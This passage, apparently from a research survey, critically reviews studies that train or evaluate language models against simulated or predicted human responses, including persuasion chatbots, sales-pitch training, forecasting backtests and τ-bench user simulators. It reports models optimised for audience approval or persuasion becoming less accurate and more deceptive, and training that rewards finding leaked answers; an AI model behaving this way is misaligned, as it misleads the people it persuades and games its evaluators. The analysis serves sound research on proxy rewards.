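The 36% improvement on unseen studies is relative to the same model before fine-tuning, which partly controls for contamination. The original model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the test experiments, but the fine-tuned model was built from that same model, so this exposure alone would not explain the difference between them. Fine-tuning might still have made the model better at using that information.

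The improvement was in how closely the predicted distributions of answers matched the real ones. As the example with averages of 50 and 52 shows, a model can come closer in every condition while its estimates of the effects get worse. Most of the variation in survey answers is unrelated to the treatment, because people differ in their politics and some questions attract more agreement than others. A model that learned only these regularities would match distributions much better than before without learning how a message changes people's answers. Anyone using such a model to select messages should score it on how well it predicts differences between conditions in unseen studies, preferably within each study.

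Training on human answers also requires answers that really came from humans. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a "degenerative process" in which results based on synthetic data feed the next generation of synthetic data. If researchers published a model's inflated effects as findings, a later model trained on that literature would learn to overestimate the power of messages. It could then score well on an archive that contained the same errors.

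### Training on events that have happened

Recorded outcomes also come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These hold many thousands of questions with known answers, such as whether a strike ended by a certain date. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on prediction market questions and relevant news headlines. Its accuracy matched or exceeded that of o1, a leading model from late 2024, and its probabilities were much better calibrated.

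A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% gives an average of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25. Saying 70% gives the lowest possible average, so training a model to lower its Brier score encourages it to report its best estimate of the probability.

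A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecaster's skill, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 90% chance will still look wrong one time in ten. This noise averages out over many questions. Waiting for outcomes is a bigger practical problem. A question about the next election may take two years to resolve, and a training run needs thousands of answers. Developers therefore use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if it did not know the outcome.

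Backtests can leak the answers in several ways. The simplest is that the event happened before the model's training cutoff. Search tools can leak them less obviously. A developer may restrict a search to pages first published before the forecast date, but websites update old pages, so a page from March can contain a sentence added in June.

The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. For example, suppose 100 questions from 2025 are about whether different events will happen before 2030. If ten of the events have happened by the end of 2026, those ten questions have resolved as "yes" and the other 90 are still open. A developer who trains only on resolved questions teaches the model to answer "yes" to this kind of question, although most of the events may never happen. The model would also do very well on a test set built the same way.

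Related questions in the training and test sets cause a similar problem. If the training set contains the winner of an election and a test question is whether the losing party's leader resigned the next day, the model has learned something that a forecaster could not have known before the election. Splitting the questions by date prevents this, as long as every test question opens after the last training question has resolved.

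Such leaks do more damage in reinforcement learning than in a single evaluation. A model that finds an updated page gets a better score, and training reinforces the search behavior that led it there. Its backtest results then improve, but its ability to forecast the future may not. This is a flaw in the test conditions rather than in the Brier score.

The Kickstarter contest avoided these problems by using ventures launched after every model's training cutoff and collecting all predictions before the outcomes were known. But such a test is slow to repeat, and this one included only 30 ventures. With that sample size, a rank correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.87.

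The contest also asked how much money each venture would raise, rather than how a change to the venture would affect that amount. Features associated with success in past records may not cause it, as with messages that quote a doctor. Training on thousands more funding records could improve a model's ranking of ventures without improving its estimates of how much a founder would gain from a change, such as adding a professional video.

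## Experiments that select or train on predicted responses

In the experiments below, researchers used simulated or predicted responses to choose a prompt, train a model or pick a chatbot's replies. Most then tested the result on people, which helps show what happens when a developer acts on the predictions. Archives of past experiments don't show this. The optimisation pressure ranges from choosing among a handful of prompts to searching through 60,000 candidate answers.

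### Choosing the most realistic prompt

A company that wants to simulate an experiment with a model first has to choose a prompt. It can compare simulated answers with real answers from people who received no treatment, and keep the prompt whose answers match best. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji checked whether this prompt also gives the most accurate treatment effects.

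Li and Ji mainly used data from the 62-country climate experiment, in which 59,508 people received one of 11 interventions or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees (up to eight) people earned by doing a work task. Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three small language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and had each one answer as that person. They measured realism by the average gap between a person's real and simulated scores, with every outcome scaled from 0 to 100.

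Li and Ji compared the prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. For all three models, the most realistic prompt included the real answers of six similar people from the same country. This prompt reduced the average gap from 24.3–26.1 points to 22.8–25.0, but raised the error in the treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the tree task, Gemini's error rose from 16.4 points to 36.7 and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. The errors rose even though the prompt contained real evidence about the effect, since the six people used as examples for a simulated treated person had received the same treatment.

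Another prompt had the model reason from a psychological theory in which values shape beliefs, beliefs create a sense of obligation, and obligation leads to action. This prompt reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations but had mixed results on realism, so a developer who kept only the most realistic prompt would have rejected it.

Realism was a poor guide partly because it hardly varied between prompts. Some outcomes are much harder to predict than others, and this accounted for 93–95% of the variation in the realism error, while the prompt accounted for less than 1%. The prompt and its interaction with the outcome accounted for 21–65% of the variation in the effect error.

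The models also exaggerated the link between attitudes and actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of trees earned. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 using the basic prompt, 0.49 using the six examples and 0.75 using the theory. A model that infers actions from attitudes will predict that a message that strengthens belief in climate change also increases the number of trees people earn.

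This can't be the whole explanation, because the theory-based prompt had the strongest link and the smallest effect errors. Li and Ji also tried telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour changes less than attitudes do. The error for the tree task fell by 2 points for one intervention, hardly changed for another and rose by 8 for a third. When they rewrote interventions to argue against climate action, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but those on the tree task followed no clear pattern. The model doesn't seem to represent how a particular intervention changes what people do.

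Realism was no better at showing where the effects could be trusted. Across countries, the realism error and the effect error had a rank correlation of 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the ten countries with the most realistic answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects, and chance alone would give one or two. Noise in the human experiment probably explains part of this. An average country had about 80 people per condition, so if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each measured effect has a standard error of about 4 points. But noise of that size cannot explain an error of 44 points. Two smaller climate experiments gave similar results. Larger models, or models trained on experiments, might do better.

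### Training on simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two messages for each source, then GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each commented on both and chose one. Each simulated person had a short biography, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

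El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce whichever of two messages most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two messages. The researchers used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and went through the training data once. This applies little optimization pressure, since always picking the better of two messages gives a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats from the original model, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100. Fine-tuning may also change the model in other ways.

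The table shows how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's. A model that had not improved would score 50%.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

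El and Zou then used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of harm. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
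| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's summary gives these changes in relative terms, which can make small differences sound large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama with text feedback, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is a larger change, from about 17 posts to 49 for Qwen with text feedback.

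The summary also pairs gains and harms from different runs. It sets the 14.0% rise beside a "6.3% increase in sales", but that gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, and the trained model's share of these purchases was 56.3%. The reported figure is the 6.3 percentage points above half, not a 6.3% increase in sales.

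Many of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. El and Zou repeated the GPT-4o check three times, but the repeats don't capture variation in which messages the models happened to write. If we treat the 1,024 messages as independent, the standard error of a difference between two misrepresentation rates is about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and none of the four increases in misrepresentation is larger than that. Qwen's 3.1-point increase in social media disinformation is about four standard errors. Each increase in populism is uncertain on its own, but populism rose in all four comparisons.

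Llama's social media posts became more popular and less likely to contain disinformation, with flagged posts falling from about 80 to 57. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. Populism and misrepresentation again rose in every case. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases, and in five of eight across both audiences, so simulated readers do not always favor invented facts.

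The disinformation check looks only for numbers or quantitative claims that were absent from the source. It classifies a post that gives 80 deaths as disinformation when the article reports at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the article left out, but not an invented quotation without a number.

The experiment also can't show that the audience's choices caused the harms, because El and Zou compared each model only with its untrained version. Any fine-tuning on a model's own messages might change how often it exaggerates. Training another copy on messages picked at random would separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

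### Did the proxy fail?

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on 38 people. Each person saw about half of 49 pairs of product descriptions. In each pair, Llama trained with text feedback wrote one description and the untrained Llama wrote the other. Participants chose which description would make them more likely to buy, and they picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

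The match is encouraging but less precise than it looks. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the choices came from only 49 pairs. If people's true preference for the trained version varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error rises to about 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is then 51% to 62%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

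The simulated customers' answers worked as a proxy if the target is a description that people say they prefer. Real customers answering the same question would have produced much the same reward, so using them instead would not necessarily have prevented the misrepresentation. The designers' instructions show that they wanted honest pitches, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

If the goal is a satisfied customer, the proxy may well have failed. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Customers might prefer that pitch and then return the case. The human test could not detect this because nobody bought or received anything. El and Zou did not test the trained election and social media messages on people, so even the gain in preference is unconfirmed there.

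For the sales task, adding honesty to the reward would be fairly easy, because a program can compare each pitch with the product description. Suppose a pitch with an invented detail wins 60% of choices and an honest one wins 50%. If the reward is the win percentage minus 20 points for each unsupported claim, the pitches score 40 and 50, and training favours the honest one. A similar rule for populism is harder to write, because El and Zou count populism as a harm but some voters may sincerely want it.

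### Choosing replies by predicted persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained their reward model on people's responses and tested it on other people. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

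The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. It predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Choosing the best of 12 shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. The divergence adds up across turns, so a conversation with seven chosen replies would reach about 11 nats.

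The method made two open-weight Llama models more persuasive, with the reward model adding 2.3 points to an average opinion shift of 7.3 points on the 100-point scale. Leading proprietary models shifted opinions by 9.8 points without the reward model and gained only about 0.6 points with it. In one of the two experiments that tested them, the reward model had no detectable effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gained less because their drafts were more alike. This fits the theory of best-of-n sampling, in which halving the spread of quality among the drafts halves the expected gain from picking the best.

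The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on a selection from the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues. This added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. One possible reason for the small gain is that a single person's change of opinion is a noisy measure of how good the conversation was. A dialogue can rank near the top because the participant was easily persuaded or moved a slider carelessly. A reward model averages over thousands of conversations, so its predictions may be a better training signal than the individual measurements it was trained on.

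The smallest Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9 with the reward model, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the gain came from choosing among the small model's drafts with a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o, so someone with only the small model could not reproduce it.

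The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. With the reward model, the Llama models made about 1.2 more factual claims per conversation. Across different prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain, so most of it must have come from something else the reward model favoured, such as better-chosen claims or a more effective tone.

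The reward model predicted changes of opinion, and selecting the replies it scored highest did change people's opinions more. As with the sales pitches, selection achieved the predicted outcome but reduced accuracy, because the score did not include it. Using data from real people did not prevent this, and chatbots that learn from their users' approval can have the same problem.

A month after the first experiment, participants who were contacted again still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o. That experiment did not use the reward model, so nobody knows how much of the reward model's additional effect lasts. If the same share persisted, 2.3 points would shrink to about 0.9, or possibly less if people later learned that some of the claims were false. The experiments recorded only opinions, so they can't show whether anyone voted differently.

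### Training explanations on predicted decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the target was a correct decision by a person. Participants read a short social media post and judged whether a human or an AI had written it. Below the post, they saw an explanation that listed features to look for but did not give a verdict.

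Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw explanations written by three leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict from a post and its explanation whether a person would answer "AI". It predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly on posts it had not seen. A similar simulator without the explanation predicted 60.8% correctly, so the first had learned something about how explanations affect people.

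Next they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better explanations. For each post, the model wrote eight, and each received the reward:

reward = 1 + ln(predicted probability of a correct decision)

This reward had a floor of −5. An explanation scored 0.89 if the simulator predicted that it would lead 90% of readers to the right answer, and −1.30 if the prediction was only 10%. The training also penalised long explanations and divergence from the original model.

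For comparison, they trained a second model the same way, but with a simulator fitted to a language model's decisions instead of the volunteers'. They trained a third to write an explanation and then judge the posts correctly itself, and a fourth to write explanations that another language model preferred. They then randomly assigned 693 new participants to explanations from one of the four models. The table shows the participants' accuracy over 7,455 decisions, adjusted for differences between people and posts.

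| Source of the training signal | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to people's decisions | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Simulator fitted to a model's decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| The model's own accuracy | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Another model's preferences | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

People's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher when the simulator was fitted to people's decisions instead of a language model's. Yet the simulator fitted to the language model had done better on its own test, with a Brier score of 0.04 compared with 0.18 for the one fitted to people. The language model's decisions were easier to predict because they were more consistent, but they differed in kind from people's. The language model identified 76.4% of the posts correctly. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI writing. If so, its answers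 are weak evidence of which explanations help people who can't.

This is good evidence that a prediction can serve as a reward when the simulator has learned from people doing the task. However, the improvement from 51.3% to 63.7% does not come from a randomised comparison, because the first figure comes from different participants, posts and explanations. The groups in the trial also ranged from 119 to 230 people. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes would average 173 and rarely differ from that by more than about 25. Either the chances were unequal, which would be harmless, or people dropped out of some groups more often, which could bias the comparison.

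The wording of the explanations may also have revealed the answer. In the first round of data collection, people identified 65.3% of AI posts when the explanation used words such as "polished" or "balanced", which suggest a machine, but only 37.3% when it used words such as "typo" or "awkward". A model in training could learn to signal the answer with such words, which would improve people's decisions without teaching them how to judge a post.

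Whether that matters depends on the goal. The model trained for its own accuracy judged 85.7% of posts correctly on a test, so if the goal is only to get correct answers, researchers should just tell people its verdict. If the goal is for people to recognise AI writing themselves, the researchers would need to remove the explanations and test the same people on new posts a week later.

### Optimising until quality falls

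Each human test of a trained model in these experiments took place at a single point in its training, so its results can't show whether more training would have helped or hurt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic attempt to measure how results change over the course of training. It avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against each smaller one, and recorded the gold model's scores along the way.

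The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers found that it followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the score starts at zero. The constant α determines how fast the score improves at first, and β determines how strongly the improvement slows and reverses. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

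For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. About two-thirds of the peak gain remains with 60,000 answers, and none remains with about 24 million. The gain from best-of-n therefore shrinks slowly in this example, and a developer who samples only a few dozen answers would never reach the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

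Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d × (α − β × log d). It used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The 11 nats in the persuasion experiment aren't directly comparable to 11 nats of reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and acted like stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that penalties beat unpenalised training, which is compatible with this result because stopping early also beats continuing past the peak.

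Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of pausing training to collect new judgments on the model's current answers and retrain the reward model. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of β × d × log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Some later methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and also found consistent overoptimisation. The problem remains without an explicit score because the preferences still cover only some of the answers the model might give.

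These curves measure how well one model's score stands in for another's. As Gao and colleagues point out, they don't measure any gap between the judges' choices and what people want. They also don't show where the peak would be for a persuasive chatbot or an explanation, because α and β depend on the reward model and its data.

Researchers could trace part of such a curve with people at a reasonable cost. Shu and colleagues' 63.7% might lie on the way up or past the peak. To find out, researchers could save five versions of the model from different stages of a longer training run and randomly assign each participant to one. Detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two versions takes about 1,400 decisions per version, so five versions would need about 7,200, roughly the size of Shu and colleagues' trial. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,000 decisions per version.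 These numbers would be somewhat higher in practice, because each participant makes several decisions that are not independent.

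## Simulated users as evaluators, checked against people

A simulated user can test a customer-service chatbot by writing the customer's side of the conversation, and it may also grade the chatbot at the end. Unrealistic grading changes only the score, without altering the conversation as unrealistic customer messages would.

A widely used test of this kind, τ-bench, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The system under test is an agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write messages. In one shop task, the simulated user plays Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. It opens the conversation, working from a description of the request that the agent cannot see. The agent asks for the customer's name, postcode and order number, finds the order in the shop's database and applies the shop's policies. Once the customer confirms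 the details, the agent records the return. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the task's designers marked as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer asked for. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

In τ-bench, the simulated user plays the customer but does not rate the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied both roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where people and language models played the same customers and rated the agent. Playing a customer named Daiki, GPT-4o wrote polished sentences and finished in three turns. A human participant in the same role typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an error, tried a username, could not say which order the purifier belonged to, and needed eight turns. Both began by giving the same name and postcode,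 so part of the difference may be due to chance in the agent's first search.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States, who together covered each of the 165 tasks three times. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer and scored each model on the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100.

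Four of the scores describe behaviour. For each feature, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase, the researchers calculate:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value / (simulator's value + people's value)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. For the fifth score, which compares outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and find the gap in each band between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

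| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

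The column for people compares the three groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people. About 42% of that gap comes from communication style, which includes features such as the use of dashes that may have no effect on an agent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indices, yet on outcomes it matched people as well as the groups of people matched each other. A developer who only wants the agent's success rate would do better with it than with DeepSeek-V3.1. Similarly, in the climate experiments, the most realistic prompt did not give the most accurate treatment effects. But Claude's errors on different tasks in a band may have cancelled out, and might not with another agent.

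More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Higher-rated GPT models tended to resemble people more, with index scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. In other model families, the rating and the index were not reliably related. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. A likely reason is that developers train models to be clear, patient and polite, which customers often are not. Four models that researchers had trained to imitate users or write like people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

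### Customers who are too easy to help

People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. Simulated customers tended to give details before the agent asked for them. When something went wrong, the simulated customers often suggested another approach, while some people complained or just repeated themselves.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models inflated the success rate when they played the customer, but the four specialised models lowered it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to these models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

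The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on one model, so another prompt might work.

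The human participants are probably closer to real customers than the simulators are, but they were paid to play customers. Someone returning an imaginary air purifier may lose patience sooner than a real customer, or care less about the refund. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out human conversations with careless role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable.

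### What the database check measures

When GPT-5.1 graded conversations that people had rated, it scored the experience higher than they did and task completion slightly lower. On whether the agent seemed human-like, with the answers "no", "partially" and "yes", its ratings were more favourable by 1.11 steps on average. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale's range, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

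The database check is not lenient in this way, but it hardly tracked people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the agent passed or failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check cannot replace human feedback.

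One reply is that a customer can't see the database. Suppose the agent tells Daiki that his refund will go to PayPal but sends it to a gift card. He leaves satisfied and discovers the error a week later. If the shop wants to know whether the agent carried out the request, it needs to check the database, because Daiki's opinion is a poor proxy for what the agent did. The database check is precise about this narrow target, but it doesn't measure whether Daiki found the conversation tiresome or would use the agent again, so a shop that also cares about those things has to measure them separately.

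The check is sometimes wrong even for the narrow target. It accepts only one final state, so it fails an agent that solves the problem in another valid way. Later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. The result also depends on the customer. If a participant forgets to mention PayPal, the database ends up in the wrong state even though the agent did everything the participant asked.

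Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. In the conversations with people, the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who read only the simulated failures would therefore put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping people explain what they want.

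### How the result depends on the user

An agent's measured success rate can change when only the simulated user changes. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, and it succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs, which varied by about 3 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. A team that upgraded its simulator between tests of two agent versions could mistake a 9-point gain like this for an improvement in the agent.

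Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on 18 shop tasks. To select the tasks, they ran every candidate five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. This set the simulated success rate at 50%. When people in the United States played the customer, the success rate was 45.2% overall, 30.8% on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% on those with a simulated rate of 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderate ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues found mostly overestimates.

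Part of this disagreement comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. If a task failed in all five simulated runs, the agent's success rate with people can't be lower, so any error in the simulated rate must be an underestimate. For tasks that passed all five, any error must be an overestimate. Five runs is also a small sample. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks that failed every run have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks that passed every run have one of 86%.

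So a simulator that behaved exactly like people would seem to underestimate the hardest tasks by 14 points and overestimate the easiest by 14. Its ECE would be about 9 points, compared with the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues measured. Chance does not explain all of the measured error, because 30.8% is well above 14%, and at the 60% level chance would lower the expected result only to 57%, not to 39%. But with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could change a level's result a lot.

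Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, which makes the bands less noisy, and their comparison of overall success rates does not use the bands. The studies found errors in the same direction on overall success, since 50% is also higher than 45.2%, but the sizes of the errors need not match because the studies used different agents and tasks.

The 45.2% depends on who took part. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time. The second group made up nearly half of the American sample, far more than its share of the population. The simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. The gap between the two groups was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although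 the 33.4% comes from only 22 people.

The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action but got the details wrong, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong model. It may have misinterpreted their requests, or the groups may differ in ways the researchers did not record. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, and 18.9 in India and among speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

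Seshadri and colleagues also asked the simulated users to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They take this as evidence that results are sensitive to the prompt. But assuming the same even spread of success rates, about 11 tasks would also change level if the five runs were repeated with the original prompt.

### Can simulated users rank chatbots?

In both τ-bench studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study shows whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four chatbots. Two were versions of a small Llama model fine-tuned on ratings of chatbot answers that 1,500 people gave in 2023. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also adapted to each person. The remaining chatbots were the original Llama model and one whose prompt described the user.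 Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to all four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them.

GPT-4o then imitated each participant, using a profile with their background and stated values. In one condition, it read the participant's transcripts and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them.

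| | Judging transcripts | Live conversation | People's self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four chatbots | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Participant's favourite chatbot identified | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Random guessing would identify the favourite 25% of the time. The last column compares people's rankings with the separate ratings they gave the same conversations. Live conversation is the harder test because GPT-4o has to act like the person as well as judge like them.

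Kirk and colleagues averaged over 1,855 rankings, so the overall scores can be right even when most individual guesses are wrong. In live conversation, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot it saw first as best 44.9% of the time and the one it saw last 7.2% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so no chatbot gained overall from this bias. If a developer always put the new version first, the same bias would make the new version look clearly better.

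The correlations rest on only four chatbots, and the differences between some of them were large. People slightly preferred the personalised fine-tuned version to the other fine-tuned version, but in the rankings after the full conversation that lead could have been chance. GPT-4o ranked these two in the opposite order from people when it judged transcripts, but in the same order in live conversation. Simulated users could therefore be used to detect that fine-tuning beat a prompt describing the user, but they were less reliable for detecting whether personalisation added anything.

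Another language model scored the users' writing from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.41 for flattery and agreement, while people averaged 1.18. For natural writing, the averages were 2.27 and 7.28. Simulated users also avoided some subjects that people raised, such as abortion. The chatbot's next reply tended to be more flattering after a person flattered it, but less flattering after a simulated user did. A developer who used simulated conversations to test whether flattery escalates would therefore get the wrong answer.

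### A benefit that people did not confirm

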